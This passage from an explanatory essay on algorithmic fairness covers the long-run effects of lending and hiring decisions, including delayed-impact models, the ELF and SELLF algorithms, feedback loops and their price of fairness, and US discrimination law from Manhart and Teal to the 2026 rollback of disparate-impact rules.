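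This doesn't always mean that borrowers gain. A lender that aims for accurate prediction can benefit when people become less likely to repay, because someone whose chance of repayment has dropped from 80% to 20% is easier to classify. Better results reported by a lender after a fairness reform therefore don't show that its borrowers are better off.

### What a refusal does

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a declined application may slightly lower a credit score. They consider this effect small next to that of a default, but show how to add it to the model. Suppose each refusal lowers a score by 20 points. A lender that cares only about profit refuses three quarters of B, so B's average falls by 1.9 points instead of rising by 13.1. The guarantee that pursuing profit causes no decline therefore depends on refusals being nearly harmless. B's average still falls further under the equal-rate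 policy, by 10.6 points, and that policy is better for B only if each refusal lowers a score by more than 37.5 points.

Valdrighi and colleagues give a medical example in which a refusal is clearly worse, because an ineffective treatment may leave a patient no sicker, while a patient who gets no treatment deteriorates. They also point out that measures like equal opportunity can improve because a policy has harmed people. If refusals make people less qualified, those people stop counting as wrongly refused.

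Recovering from a refusal may also be harder for one group than for another. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, measure the least effort a rejected applicant would need to make to get approved. For example, one applicant might need to earn $200 more, and an otherwise comparable one $400 more. In mortgage data, they found that rejected women needed to make more effort on average than rejected men, even under models that met standard group criteria. Modest changes to the predictions could cut the gap by more than half. They also suggest that a refusal may deprive people of the money they need to become creditworthy, though their measure of the distance to approval doesn't test this.

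Field experiments offer more direct evidence on what happens to people near the cutoff. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2006) describes a trial in which a South African lender encouraged its loan officers to approve a random selection of applicants it would normally have rejected. According to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, the sample consisted of 787 rejected applicants whom the lender considered potentially creditworthy. The loans cost 200% a year, but Karlan and Zinman found significant net benefits for the borrowers, and the loans were also profitable for the lender.

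A trial like this compares applicants who were given a loan with applicants who were refused one, so it can't separate the benefit of a loan from the harm of a refusal. That hardly matters when choosing between policies, because the choice depends on the difference between the two outcomes. The result suggests that this lender's cutoff was too strict for both the lender's interests and its applicants', which resembles the case of underestimated scores. It doesn't support lending to everyone, because the trial excluded applicants whom loan officers found egregiously uncreditworthy.

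Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2022) found more modest effects in Nigeria, where a digital lender approved people at random regardless of their credit score. After about three months, approval had substantially raised people's subjective well-being but had no significant effect on other measures of welfare. The researchers could rule out large short-term rises or falls in income and spending. Three months is a short time for judging the effects of a loan, and neither trial compared fairness criteria. Both trials randomised loans to individuals, whereas a switch to demographic parity would change how the lender treats a whole group.

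### Whether anyone knows the effect on scores

The model also requires the lender to know how a loan changes a score. Burke, Mihaly and Jamison (2019), in *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling*, tested a loan designed to improve people's credit by randomly encouraging some people to take it. On average, the loan had no effect on borrowers' scores, but people who already had other loans fared worse and people without any fared better.

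A product sold for this purpose may work differently from an ordinary loan, but the finding still casts doubt on a function Δ(x) that depends only on the current score. Two people with a score of 650 may react in opposite ways to the same loan. If existing debt is more common in one group, the groups will have different outcome curves even at the same score.

Liu and colleagues justify their third simplification, the single round, by arguing that designers usually know when they will next review a system, and that over longer periods the wider economy may matter more than the lender's choices.

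### Learning the effects from past decisions

A lender that doesn't know how its decisions affect people can try to measure the effects. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm for this called ELF ("Enforcing Long-term Fairness"). ELF needs a record of past decisions, but no formula for their effects. For each person, the record must give the features used, the group, the true outcome, the decision and a later measure of well-being, such as the savings rate two years on.

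The user sets a minimum τ for a group's average well-being and a tolerated probability of error δ. ELF must then return a decision rule that satisfies

Pr(average well-being of the group under the new rule ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ,

or else report "No Solution Found". The probability refers to the data: if many lenders each ran ELF on their own records, at most a share δ of them would receive a rule that breaks the requirement. A user can set one requirement per group. With two groups and δ at 10% for each, the chance that at least one requirement fails can be as high as 20%.

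ELF divides the records into two parts. It then uses one part to search for an accurate rule that seems likely to meet the requirement, and the other to test that rule.

The test is difficult because the records show what happened under the old rule. ELF solves this by reweighting them, a technique known as importance sampling. It multiplies each person's measured result by

(chance of that decision under the new rule) / (chance of that decision under the old rule).

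Suppose the old rule gave applicants with a score of 600 a 20% chance of a loan and the new rule would give them 40%. Of 100 past applicants with that score, 20 got loans and lost 37.5 points on average, while the other 80 applicants' scores did not change. The borrowers' results count double, because 40% is twice 20%, and the others' count three quarters, because 60% is three quarters of 80%. The weighted average is −15 points, which is the expected change if 40% of these people had borrowed. Since the records include refused applicants, this method also counts any harm from refusal.

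Finally, ELF subtracts a safety margin from the estimate and accepts the new rule only if the result still meets the minimum. One option is to calculate the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only the smallest and largest possible values. If scores can change by −150 to +75 points, no weight exceeds 2 and δ is 10%, the margin for a group of 1,000 people is about 15 points, more than B's whole gain under profit alone. For 10,000 people, it is about 5 points. Weber and colleagues also offer a margin based on Student's t-test, which is usually narrower but assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed.

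Weber and colleagues prove that ELF keeps to the error rate δ. They also prove that, given enough data, it will find a fair rule if one exists that clears the minimum with some room to spare. Both proofs rest on conditions that are demanding for a lender:

- The old rule must have had some chance of making every decision the new rule might make. A lender with a strict cutoff of 700 has never lent to anyone at 600, so its records contain nothing to reweight.
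- A decision must have the same effect whichever rule produced it.
- The world must not have changed since the lender collected the data. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that this is awkward for a method that has to wait years for its measurements.

Some lenders have deliberately met the first condition. *Microcredit in Theory and Practice* describes a lender near Manila that used a scoring model to separate marginal applicants from the clearly creditworthy and uncreditworthy, and approved the marginal ones with preassigned probabilities. A lender could reweight such records if it also followed up the people it refused.

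Weber and colleagues used records of young people in the US foster care system. The rule had to predict who would have a full-time job after leaving care, which might affect whether someone receives financial aid. The rule was also required to leave neither White nor Black youth worse off on average than the existing rule did. Across 500 trials in the main experiment, ELF never returned a rule that broke this requirement. With fewer than 1,000 records it returned no rule at all, and with 4,096 it returned one 91% of the time. With 1,000 records it was 83% accurate, while the other methods exceeded 90%, but the difference shrank as the data grew. Methods designed for demographic parity, equal opportunity and similar criteria always failed the requirement for Black youth.

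This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The other methods weren't designed to meet the requirement they failed. More importantly, Weber and colleagues simulated the delayed impact with a formula that added a fixed amount for a positive prediction to random variation that depended on race, so a positive prediction always helped. Under that formula, a group does at least as well as before exactly when it receives at least as many positive predictions as before. The experiment confirms that the statistical guarantee works, but it does not include the case that worried Liu and colleagues, in which a favourable decision harms the person who receives it.

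The guarantee also depends on the chosen minimum, τ. In the main examples, τ is the group's average under the existing rule. If that rule lowers B's average score by 8 points, a new rule that lowers it by 7 meets the requirement.

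## Long-run fairness when feedback repeats

A lender's decisions this year affect the scores it sees next year, which affect its next decisions, so small differences can grow. In a policing example from Gohar and colleagues, officers sent to one area record more incidents there, and those records become a reason to send more officers. A model with only one round of lending leaves out these feedback loops.

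### The lender as a Markov decision process

Researchers usually describe repeated feedback as a Markov decision process. For a lender, it has four parts:

- The state is the current make-up of the population, such as the share of each group at each score.
- The decision is the choice of who gets a loan.
- The transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the decision.
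- The reward is the lender's profit in that round.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and decision, so the state has to include anything from the past that still matters. Without a fairness norm, the lender looks for the policy with the highest expected total

R(1) + γ · R(2) + γ² · R(3) + …,

where R(t) is the reward in round t and the discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight.

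Suppose both groups are large and everyone has a score of 600 or 700. Three quarters of A and one quarter of B start at 700. As before, borrowers at 700 have a 90% chance of repaying and borrowers at 600 have a 50% chance. Borrowers who repay have a score of 700 in the next round, and those who default have 600. A refusal changes nothing. If a share a of some group is at 700 and the lender lends to everyone, the share in the next round is

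0.9a + 0.5(1 − a) = 0.5 + 0.4a.

Group A's share rises from 75% to 80% and then 82%, while Group B's rises from 25% to 60% and then 74%. Both shares settle at 83%, the share that this formula leaves unchanged.

A long-run norm for such a process can require equal acceptance rates in every round, equal accumulated benefit, or groups that are equally qualified once the population has settled. Gohar and colleagues describe a norm for accumulated benefit, return parity, which allows the groups' expected long-run rewards to differ by at most a set amount. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (Rateike, Valera and Forré, 2024) aims for a fair equilibrium in which the groups are equally qualified.

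The table applies these norms to three policies, with benefit measured as the change in a group's share at 700.

| Policy | Equal rates every round | Equal accumulated gain | Equal qualifications in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to everyone | holds | fails: A gains 8 points, B gains 58 | holds, at 83% |
| Lend to nobody | holds | holds: neither group gains | fails: 75% and 25% |
| Lend only at 700 | fails | fails: A loses 75 points, B loses 25 | holds, at 0% |

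If the lender lends only to people at 700, a tenth of them default and fall to 600 in each round, and nobody at 600 gets the loan they would need to move up. Eventually everyone in both groups is at 600. The groups are then equally qualified, but only because the policy has lowered scores in both. Equal gains for the two groups have a different weakness, since they leave the original gap between them in place.

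Keeping two groups equally qualified can also require serving them at permanently unequal rates. Suppose a tenth of B's members at 700 fall back to 600 after each round for reasons unrelated to lending, such as irregular work. If the lender serves half of A each round, starting with the highest scores, the share of A at 700 settles at 42%. To bring B to the same share, the lender has to serve 59% of B every round.

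### Early work on hiring, departing users and simulation

In *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, Hu and Chen (2017) modelled workers who choose how much to invest in their skills. A group with fewer resources invests less, so its members do worse and the group gains a worse reputation, which reinforces the difference. Hu and Chen found that this disparity can persist even when every hiring decision satisfies a version of individual fairness.

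Hu and Chen propose a labour market in which firms first hire for temporary jobs, taking the same proportion of each group, and then choose the best performers for permanent jobs without any constraint. Workers who do well improve their group's reputation as well as their own, so the parity requirement need not be permanent. In an earlier version, *Fairness at Equilibrium in the Labor Market* (2017), they report that this leaves some people better off and nobody worse off than if firms ignored group membership or judged individuals by group averages. Liu and colleagues compare the proposal to older economic arguments for affirmative action.

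*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) examines what happens when people leave a system that serves them badly. Developers usually train a speech recogniser to make as few errors as possible on average, so a small group, such as non-native speakers, has little influence on the result. Suppose the recogniser has 900 majority users and 100 minority users. A change that lowers the majority's error rate by one percentage point improves the average as long as it raises the minority's by less than nine. If half of the minority then leaves, the next such change can raise the error rate of those who remain by almost 18 points and still improve the average.

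Hashimoto and colleagues show that this loop can make a model unfair even if it was fair at first. They propose training the model for the worst case among all user populations close to the observed one. They prove that this limits the minority's expected error at every step, even if the developer doesn't know who belongs to the minority. In a test with a text autocomplete system, it also improved minority users' satisfaction. In *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulate a similar loop in lending, where repeated unjust refusals or seeing how their peers fare can lead applicants to opt out.

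Google's *ML-fairness-gym* provides components for building simple simulations of such feedback loops. D'Amour and co-authors used it in *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020). Later papers cite that work for the finding that fairness in every round doesn't guarantee long-run fairness. Its lending simulation has become a common test for new methods.

Different models often give conflicting results. A 2020 conference paper quoted in VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* attributes this to two opposing effects. A favourable decision can give people a "leg-up" that helps them become qualified, or it can reduce their motivation to improve. A fairness constraint helps only if the leg-up effect is stronger, so the same constraint can help in one setting and harm in another.

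### Equal gains and where they come from

Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, define long-run fairness by how much each group gains from a series of decisions. Their qualification gain function assigns a number to each change in a person's state, such as +50 for a rise from 600 to 650. A person's total is the sum of these gains over all rounds. If G_A and G_B are the groups' average expected totals, qualification gain parity requires

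G_A − G_B = 0.

This norm ignores the groups' different starting points, so lending to nobody satisfies it. To account for these, Lear and Zhang add an imaginary earlier round in which both groups have the same qualifications. In the lending example, suppose 50% of each group was at 700 in that round. Then Group A has gained 25 points before the lender's first decision, and Group B has lost 25. If the lender lends to everyone, each group's total gain is 33 points, so the policy passes.

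Lear and Zhang also split the gap into three parts, using two imaginary policies for comparison. Under one, the lender refuses everyone in every round. Under the other, people's scores develop as they do under the real policy, but the calculation credits people in each round only with what they would have gained after a refusal. Each part is a difference between the groups in one of the following:

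- The direct effect is what people gain from loans in the round in which they receive them.
- The indirect effect is the change in their other gains that arises because earlier loans moved them to different scores.
- The spurious effect is what they would have gained if the lender had refused everyone.

These parts can cancel out. Suppose A's members would gain ten points on average without any loans, perhaps through help from their families, and B's would gain none. If there is no indirect effect, the lender satisfies the norm when its loans directly raise B's average by ten points more than A's. An auditor who looks only at the total can't see that the loans are making up for a difference the lender didn't cause.

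Benefit fairness, an individual norm that Plecko and Bareinboim proposed in 2023, is related to the direct effect. It requires that people from different groups who would benefit equally from a loan have the same chance of getting one. If applicants from each group have the same distribution of possible benefits, benefit fairness makes the direct effects equal. Otherwise it conflicts with equal direct effects. In the one-round lending example, a loan's expected effect depends only on the borrower's score, so the cutoff rule satisfies benefit fairness. Yet its loans raise A's average by 39 points and B's by only 13.

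Lear and Zhang trained one program to maximise profit with a penalty for the gain gap, and a second with an additional penalty for breaches of benefit fairness. They tested both in the lending simulation of D'Amour and co-authors, using repayment probabilities learned from two real loan datasets. Both programs had smaller gain gaps than three existing methods, although the additional penalty tended to reduce profit. The direct effect changed more during training than the indirect effect, which suggests that a lender can correct the immediate effects of its loans more easily than the later ones.

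### When only borrowers reveal whether they repay

A lender learns whether people repay only if it gives them a loan. Researchers call such records selective labels. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, study a lender that must keep the gap between two groups within a tolerance ω in every round. They consider gaps in equal opportunity, in how often decisions are correct, and in the share of people who would repay.

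Checking fairness only among borrowers can be useless. Equal opportunity compares groups' acceptance rates among people who would repay, but every borrower has already been accepted. Each group's rate is therefore 100%, however the lender treats everyone else.

The lender could instead use a program to predict whether the people it refused would have repaid. Let r be the share of a group that the lender refuses, and e the amount by which the program overestimates repayment among them. For the share of people who would repay,

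observed gap = true gap + (r_A · e_A − r_B · e_B).

Under the small lender's cutoff rule, 80% of A and 60% of B would repay, a true gap of 20 points. The lender refuses a quarter of A and three quarters of B. Suppose the program predicts that 80% of the refused applicants in each group would have repaid, when the true figure is 50%. The observed gap is then 20 + (0.25 · 30 − 0.75 · 30), or only 5 points. The program overestimates repayment by 30 points among refused applicants in both groups, but this error hides most of the gap because the lender refuses B three times as often.

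Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the true gap stays within ω if the observed gap and the error term in brackets each stay within ω/2. Equal opportunity needs stricter limits. The lender can't measure its errors on refused applicants directly, but it can estimate them by reweighting earlier borrowers to resemble the people it now refuses. As with ELF, this works only if earlier policies had some chance of accepting each kind of applicant.

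Their algorithm, SELLF ("SElective Labels in Long-term Fairness"), therefore penalises policies under which refused applicants differ too much from past borrowers. In effect, the lender makes some risky loans to learn about people it would otherwise refuse. The penalty has to be moderate, because too large a penalty made the program accept too many people and widened the gap in one test.

In the main test, each applicant has one of ten scores, which rises by one if they repay and falls by one if they default. Like the small lender, the lender here needs an 80% chance of repayment to break even. Each program starts with 1,000 units of money, and the tolerance is 0.05.

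| Program | Gap in equal opportunity | Profit over the run |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues profit alone | 0.38 | 625 |
| Three constrained methods that see only borrowers' outcomes | 0.30 to 0.41 | 627 to 630 |
| One method that sees everyone's outcomes | 0.05 | 157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 246 |

The paper's text gives SELLF's gap as 0.05 instead of 0.03. On either figure, SELLF removed most of the gap but reduced profit by about three fifths. In a simulation of school admissions, no program met the tolerance. SELLF and the method given every outcome had the smallest gaps, at 0.12, compared with 0.15 for the program optimized only for profit. The programs had less effect in this simulation because students' starting points strongly influenced their later qualifications.

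### The price of fairness over one round and many

A policy that loses money at first can become profitable later. In the two-score model, lending to everyone in B loses the lender 1 per person in the first round, because most of B's members score 600. The losses shrink as people's scores rise, and the lender has recovered them after twelve rounds. Lending only to B's members who score 700 earns 0.125 per person in the first round, but this profit falls by a tenth each round. Without discounting, lending to everyone has earned more in total by round 19.

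*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* studies this trade-off more generally. It calls a policy α-fair if the gap between the groups' average scores after the decisions is at most α. The price of fairness is

1 − (profit of the best fair policy)/(profit of the best policy)

in the worst case. If the price is 0, fairness costs nothing, and if it is 1, fairness uses up the whole profit. Over one round, the price can come arbitrarily close to 1 as α approaches zero. This can happen even if the groups are almost identical at the start, provided the lender refuses people whose loans would on average both lose money and lower their scores.

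Over many rounds, the lender can use an investment policy, lending to everyone whose score would rise on average, even if the loan is expected to lose money. With the small lender's figures, it would lend to applicants at 650 and 700 but refuse those at 600, whose scores would fall on average, so the policy would not help most of B.

The paper proves two results about such policies, each of which holds with a probability of at least 99%. If scores change after every loan and the lender keeps lending only to people who have always succeeded, the gap between the groups shrinks, and over a long enough run the price of fairness falls to roughly the probability of failure. If people instead get several loans before their scores change, good and bad luck average out, so the gap can become as small as the lender likes and the price of fairness falls to zero. Both results about the price also require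 that α not be too small.

The conditions are demanding. The result with a score change after every loan requires failure to be very rare among the people the lender may select. With scores from 0 to 100 and a ten-point advantage for group A, the highest failure rate allowed could be 1% or lower, depending on a constant that the theorem leaves open. At a failure rate of 1%, a loan loses money only if a default costs more than 99 times what a repaid loan earns. Few ordinary lenders would therefore have any unprofitable applicants to invest in. The other result assumes that a loan raises the score on average at every starting score, which rules out the harm to borrowers that Liu and colleagues found.

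A simulation suggests that investment can also work when some of these conditions fail. Over 100 rounds with a million simulated people, the investment policy reduced the gap between the groups and earned more than a policy that maximised immediate profit or either of two policies that limited the gap in each round. The paper calls the early loss a "down payment", which the lender recovers later if it can afford to wait.

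### Group and individual fairness over time

The lender could keep the gap between group averages small and still treat similar people differently. Cimpean and colleagues used a framework called FAReL to train programs to pursue performance, group fairness and individual fairness together. Their simulations include feedback because each hire changes the team that the next applicant would join, and security checks on transactions affect customers' satisfaction.

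Whether group and individual fairness occurred together depended on the task. In hiring, programs trained only to build a strong team did well on all five group measures but less well on individual fairness. Programs trained for demographic parity also did poorly on individual fairness. One measure of individual fairness compared everyone's chances, and the other compared each person's result with those of the five most similar people. Programs that did well on one tended to do poorly on the other.

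In fraud detection, too, programs with similar performance differed widely in equal opportunity and predictive parity. The choice of similarity metric mattered more there than in hiring.

Measuring fairness over a larger window of past decisions allowed hiring programs to be fairer to individuals while still performing well, and it improved group fairness in fraud-detection programs. But Cimpean and colleagues conclude that changing the window can't reconcile conflicting aims.

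They also gave some hiring programs a small extra reward for hiring men. Measured individual fairness rose, so a better score on such a measure doesn't show that a system's objective is unbiased.

### Whether later equality justifies unequal treatment now

Some of these results support treating people unequally for a time. Hu and Chen's parity requirement is temporary, and an investment policy involves losses now for gains later. Lear and Zhang describe earlier work in which banning the direct use of group membership could hinder long-run fairness. Palit and colleagues add that a policy trained on biased records may keep excluding the same people. A defender of temporary unequal treatment can therefore argue that equal treatment also harms people, by leaving them at a disadvantage.

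The main objection is that the later equality is only a prediction, which depends on the model. The two-score model assumes that a default doesn't lower the score of someone at 600. Suppose instead that it lowers their score to 500, where only one borrower in ten repays and returns to 600. Anyone who defaults at 700 still drops to 600. The table shows the share of each group at 700 if the lender lends to everyone.

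| | Two scores: A | Two scores: B | Three scores: A | Three scores: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 75% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| After one round | 80% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| After two rounds | 82% | 74% | 76% | 55% |
| In the end | 83% | 83% | 45% | 45% |

The groups eventually become equal in both models, but in the three-score model another 45% of each group ends up at 500, where nobody started. After one round, 37.5% of B has already fallen to 500 in the three-score model, but a lender that tracks only the share at 700 can't tell which model is right.

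The people harmed may also not be the people who benefit. Members of B who default early lose their credit standing, while later applicants benefit from the group's progress. If loans are limited, some members of A at 700 also go without one. B's later progress compensates these people only if they return and benefit from it.

Every policy has losers, including the policy of treating people equally now. A defender of the temporary policy can point this out, but it doesn't fully answer someone whom the lender refused because of group membership. The lender can't justify that refusal by the applicant's own score, as it could under equal treatment, and has to appeal instead to a benefit for other people that may never come.

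Models of repeated decisions also simplify the social setting. In a simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, a court chooses between bail and jail. Only a person's number of prior offences can change, and only if they reoffend on bail, so jail has no effect on anyone's later life. In *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023) compare research on fair prediction with research on ethical decision-making over many steps. They find a "somewhat fractured" literature in which research communities have conceived of harms independently. They also examine how viable different techniques are in each setting.

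People who build such models largely concede that the models are simplified. Valdrighi and colleagues say that their court simulation doesn't fully represent the justice system and that technical measures alone can't address wider social and institutional bias. They suggest retraining a system periodically as conditions change. Google defends simple simulations as a way to explore long-run effects that a comparison of error rates can miss. That is a good reason to use models to look for ways a policy could fail, but a weaker reason to rely on a prediction that it will succeed.

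A lender that relies on such a prediction can at least test it by setting a deadline. The two-score model predicts a gap of 8 points at 700 after two rounds, while the three-score model predicts about 20. If the lender commits in advance to stop unless the gap has fallen to around 8 points by then, it can find out that the two-score model is too optimistic before it makes a third round of loans.

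## What laws and published AI rules require

A lender cannot simply pick the reading of fairness it prefers, because discrimination law restricts how it may treat applicants. In the United States, two Supreme Court employment cases deal directly with the choice between fairness to individuals and fairness to groups. Both arose under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against employment discrimination.

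National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) describes two theories of discrimination under Title VII. Disparate treatment occurs when an employer intentionally treats someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice falls more harshly on one group, which can be unlawful without proof of intent. Once a worker identifies such a practice, the employer has to show that it is job-related and a business necessity. Even then, the worker can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative.

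### A true generalisation about women

Women live longer than men on average, so a pension for a woman usually costs more. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power therefore made its female employees contribute 14.84% more than comparable men. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII, even though the generalisation about women's longevity was true.

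The Department argued that women as a class lost nothing over their whole lifetimes, because they paid more while working and received correspondingly more in retirement. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that the statute protects "any individual", and that many women would not live as long as the average man. Those women took home smaller paychecks and got nothing back for it later. The majority asked whether the employer would have treated a person differently "but for that person's sex". One woman's payslip and the contribution rate for men are enough to answer that, so a small, fixed amount of evidence can prove a breach.

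When men and women contribute equally, men subsidise women's pensions to some extent. The majority accepted this and noted that in any insurance scheme the better risks subsidise the poorer ones, as when unmarried workers help pay for the pensions of married ones. It left the question of fairness between whole classes to Congress.

Chief Justice Burger, dissenting on this point, thought the case differed from ordinary stereotyping. A woman can refute the assumption that she is too weak for heavy labour, but when her contributions are set, nobody can know when she will die. He argued that where an employer can't tailor a programme to individuals, nothing should stop it from using reliable statistics.

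A lender is in much the same position as the pension fund, since it can't know who will repay. *Manhart* does not forbid employers to generalise from other facts about people. The problem was that the Department had used only sex, although many things affect how long a person lives. Under the ruling, an employer could still set aside equal sums for everyone and let each retiree buy a pension on the open market, where insurers could still use separate mortality tables for men and women. Burger found this limit on the ruling anomalous.

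### A fair total after an unfair test

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency required candidates for permanent supervisor posts to pass a written exam. Four black employees who had done the job provisionally for almost two years failed it and sued. The state made its promotions more than a year after they sued, about a month before trial. The pass rates and promotion rates below come from the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion.

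| | Black candidates | White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Took the exam | 48 | 259 |
| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) |
| Promoted in the end | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) |

Of those who passed, 42% of the black candidates and 17% of the white candidates got a promotion. The second stage more than offset the disparity from the first, and the state argued that this overall result, the "bottom line", was a complete defence.

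Five justices disagreed, and Justice Brennan, writing for them, read Title VII as guaranteeing each person the chance to compete on job-related criteria. Promoting 11 black candidates therefore did not answer the complaint of those the exam had excluded. The U.S. Supreme Court had said in an earlier case that an employer's treatment of others in the group can be "of little comfort to the victims". A member of group B who is refused a loan could say the same when the small lender offers next month's loan to someone else in B. The majority did not find the exam unlawful, because Connecticut could still try to prove that it measured skills the job required.

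Justice Powell, in a dissent that three other justices joined, focused on how the plaintiffs tried to prove discrimination. They had inferred it from group pass rates, then objected when the state replied with group promotion rates. "They cannot have it both ways," Powell wrote. He predicted that employers would drop tests or pay for expensive validation, and that public employers with little money might resort to "simple quota hiring".

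The majority's norm considers both the individual and the group. It protects the individual, but a candidate who fails an exam has a disparate-impact claim only if the exam also disproportionately excludes her group. A white candidate who failed the same irrelevant exam would have had no such claim, although it was unfair to him in the same way.

Powell also noticed that an employer could get around the ruling by merging the exam score with its other criteria into a single decision, which would leave no separate stage to challenge. Connecticut could then have promoted black candidates in proportion to their numbers, about 7 instead of 11, without liability. Many AI systems similarly combine all of an applicant's features into one score. Under *Teal*, a hiring system that first filters applicants and then ranks those who pass is easier to challenge than one that does both at once, even if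 the two systems pick the same people.

### The four-fifths rule and the calendar

The usual test for disparate impact in hiring comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which several federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. In *Teal*, the black pass rate of 54.2% was 68% of the white pass rate of 79.5%, so the exam failed the test. Five more black candidates would have had to pass for it to meet the standard. On the final promotions, the white rate was 59% of the black rate, which under the same rule would be evidence of adverse impact on white candidates.

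Because the rule compares ratios instead of gaps, rates of 100% and 80% pass, while rates of 2% and 1% fail.

The rule was made for employment, but it can also be applied to the small lender. The cutoff rule fails every month, because 25% is a third of 75%, and the equal-rate rule passes every month. The alternating rule's result depends on how many months the auditor combines.

| Months in each audit | Lower rate as a share of the higher | Verdict |
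|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | evidence of adverse impact |
| 2 | 100% | passes |
| 3 | 50% | evidence of adverse impact |
| 7 | 75% | evidence of adverse impact |
| 9 | 80% | just passes |
| 12 | 100% | passes |

An auditor who checks quarterly would report adverse impact every quarter, against B in the first and A in the second, while one who checks yearly would report none. The guidelines tend to favour longer periods. They call for employers to check at least once a year, and they allow evidence from a longer period where the numbers are too small to be reliable.

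The guidelines also favour judging a selection process by its bottom line. The agencies stated that they would not usually act against one component if the process as a whole had no adverse impact. They added that a person excluded by that component could still sue, as the *Teal* plaintiffs did. An agency can therefore accept the overall result while a plaintiff uses the same record to challenge one component.

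### Why separate thresholds are risky

Passing the four-fifths rule would not make the alternating rule lawful. If A and B are racial groups, everyone the lender refuses in January would have got a loan but for their race. Those refusals are disparate treatment regardless of what the lender does in February.

The equal-rate rule has a milder form of the same weakness. An applicant in A with a score of 700 has a two-in-three chance of a loan, but would be certain to get one in B. The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans lenders from discriminating against "any applicant" on the basis of race, sex and several other characteristics. The ban in employment is more specific. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

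In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam because of the racial pattern in its results. Before discarding results for that reason, an employer needs a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

Shields that equalise group rates fit badly with this law because they override some decisions on the basis of group. A plaintiff could also prove her case from the shield's logs, which would record that the model approved her, the shield refused her, and an approved applicant from the other group would have kept the loan.

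A developer can instead use group data only during training. This avoids the most obvious form of unequal treatment, but the developer's intent may still matter. The current federal commentary on lending, quoted in National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), covers neutral criteria that act as proxies if a lender designed them to advantage or disadvantage people by protected characteristics. A feature chosen to raise group B's acceptance rate could fall under that wording.

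Federal agencies have also withdrawn permissions that employers and lenders relied on. In 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, voted to rescind its roughly 40-year-old affirmative action guidelines. For-profit lenders that run special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups may no longer use race, sex or national origin as a qualification, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Issues New Fair Lending Rule on Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2026).

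### Disparate impact in late 2026

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The EEOC told its staff to close most pending investigations based only on disparate impact by the end of that September, and to send complainants letters allowing them to sue on their own (Mondaq, *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact*). One complainant sued the EEOC over this in October 2025. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal funds that December, and by August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing such claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

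The legal argument behind the change appears in a Justice Department opinion of June 2026, which Mondaq's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) summarises. The department holds that liability for unequal effects alone puts a "racial thumb on the scales", because employers start choosing policies for their racial results. It would keep disparate impact only as a way to expose hidden intent, with three limits:

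- A practice need only be "rational, convenient, or helpful for serving a valid business purpose", and tests of aptitude or knowledge count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise.
- The plaintiff must show that the practice itself caused the disparity.
- The plaintiff must also find an alternative that works equally well for the employer and has less impact.

On that reading, the *Teal* plaintiffs would probably have lost at the first step. A group of former agency leaders replied that the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact as compatible. They also objected, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, that the department relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined. The department's opinion binds no court, and Title VII hasn't changed, so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims.

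Lending law has changed more. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rewrote Regulation B, which implements ECOA, to state that ECOA contains no "effects test". The rule took effect on July 21. It doesn't change the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims in 2015, so Mondaq's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts that it will mainly affect credit cards, car loans and personal loans. The small lender's cutoff rule now carries much less federal legal risk if the lender makes unsecured loans, but the threefold difference in acceptance rates can still support a claim if it makes home loans. State laws also remain in force.

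That rule may not last. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn parts of it. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced the suit for one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs.

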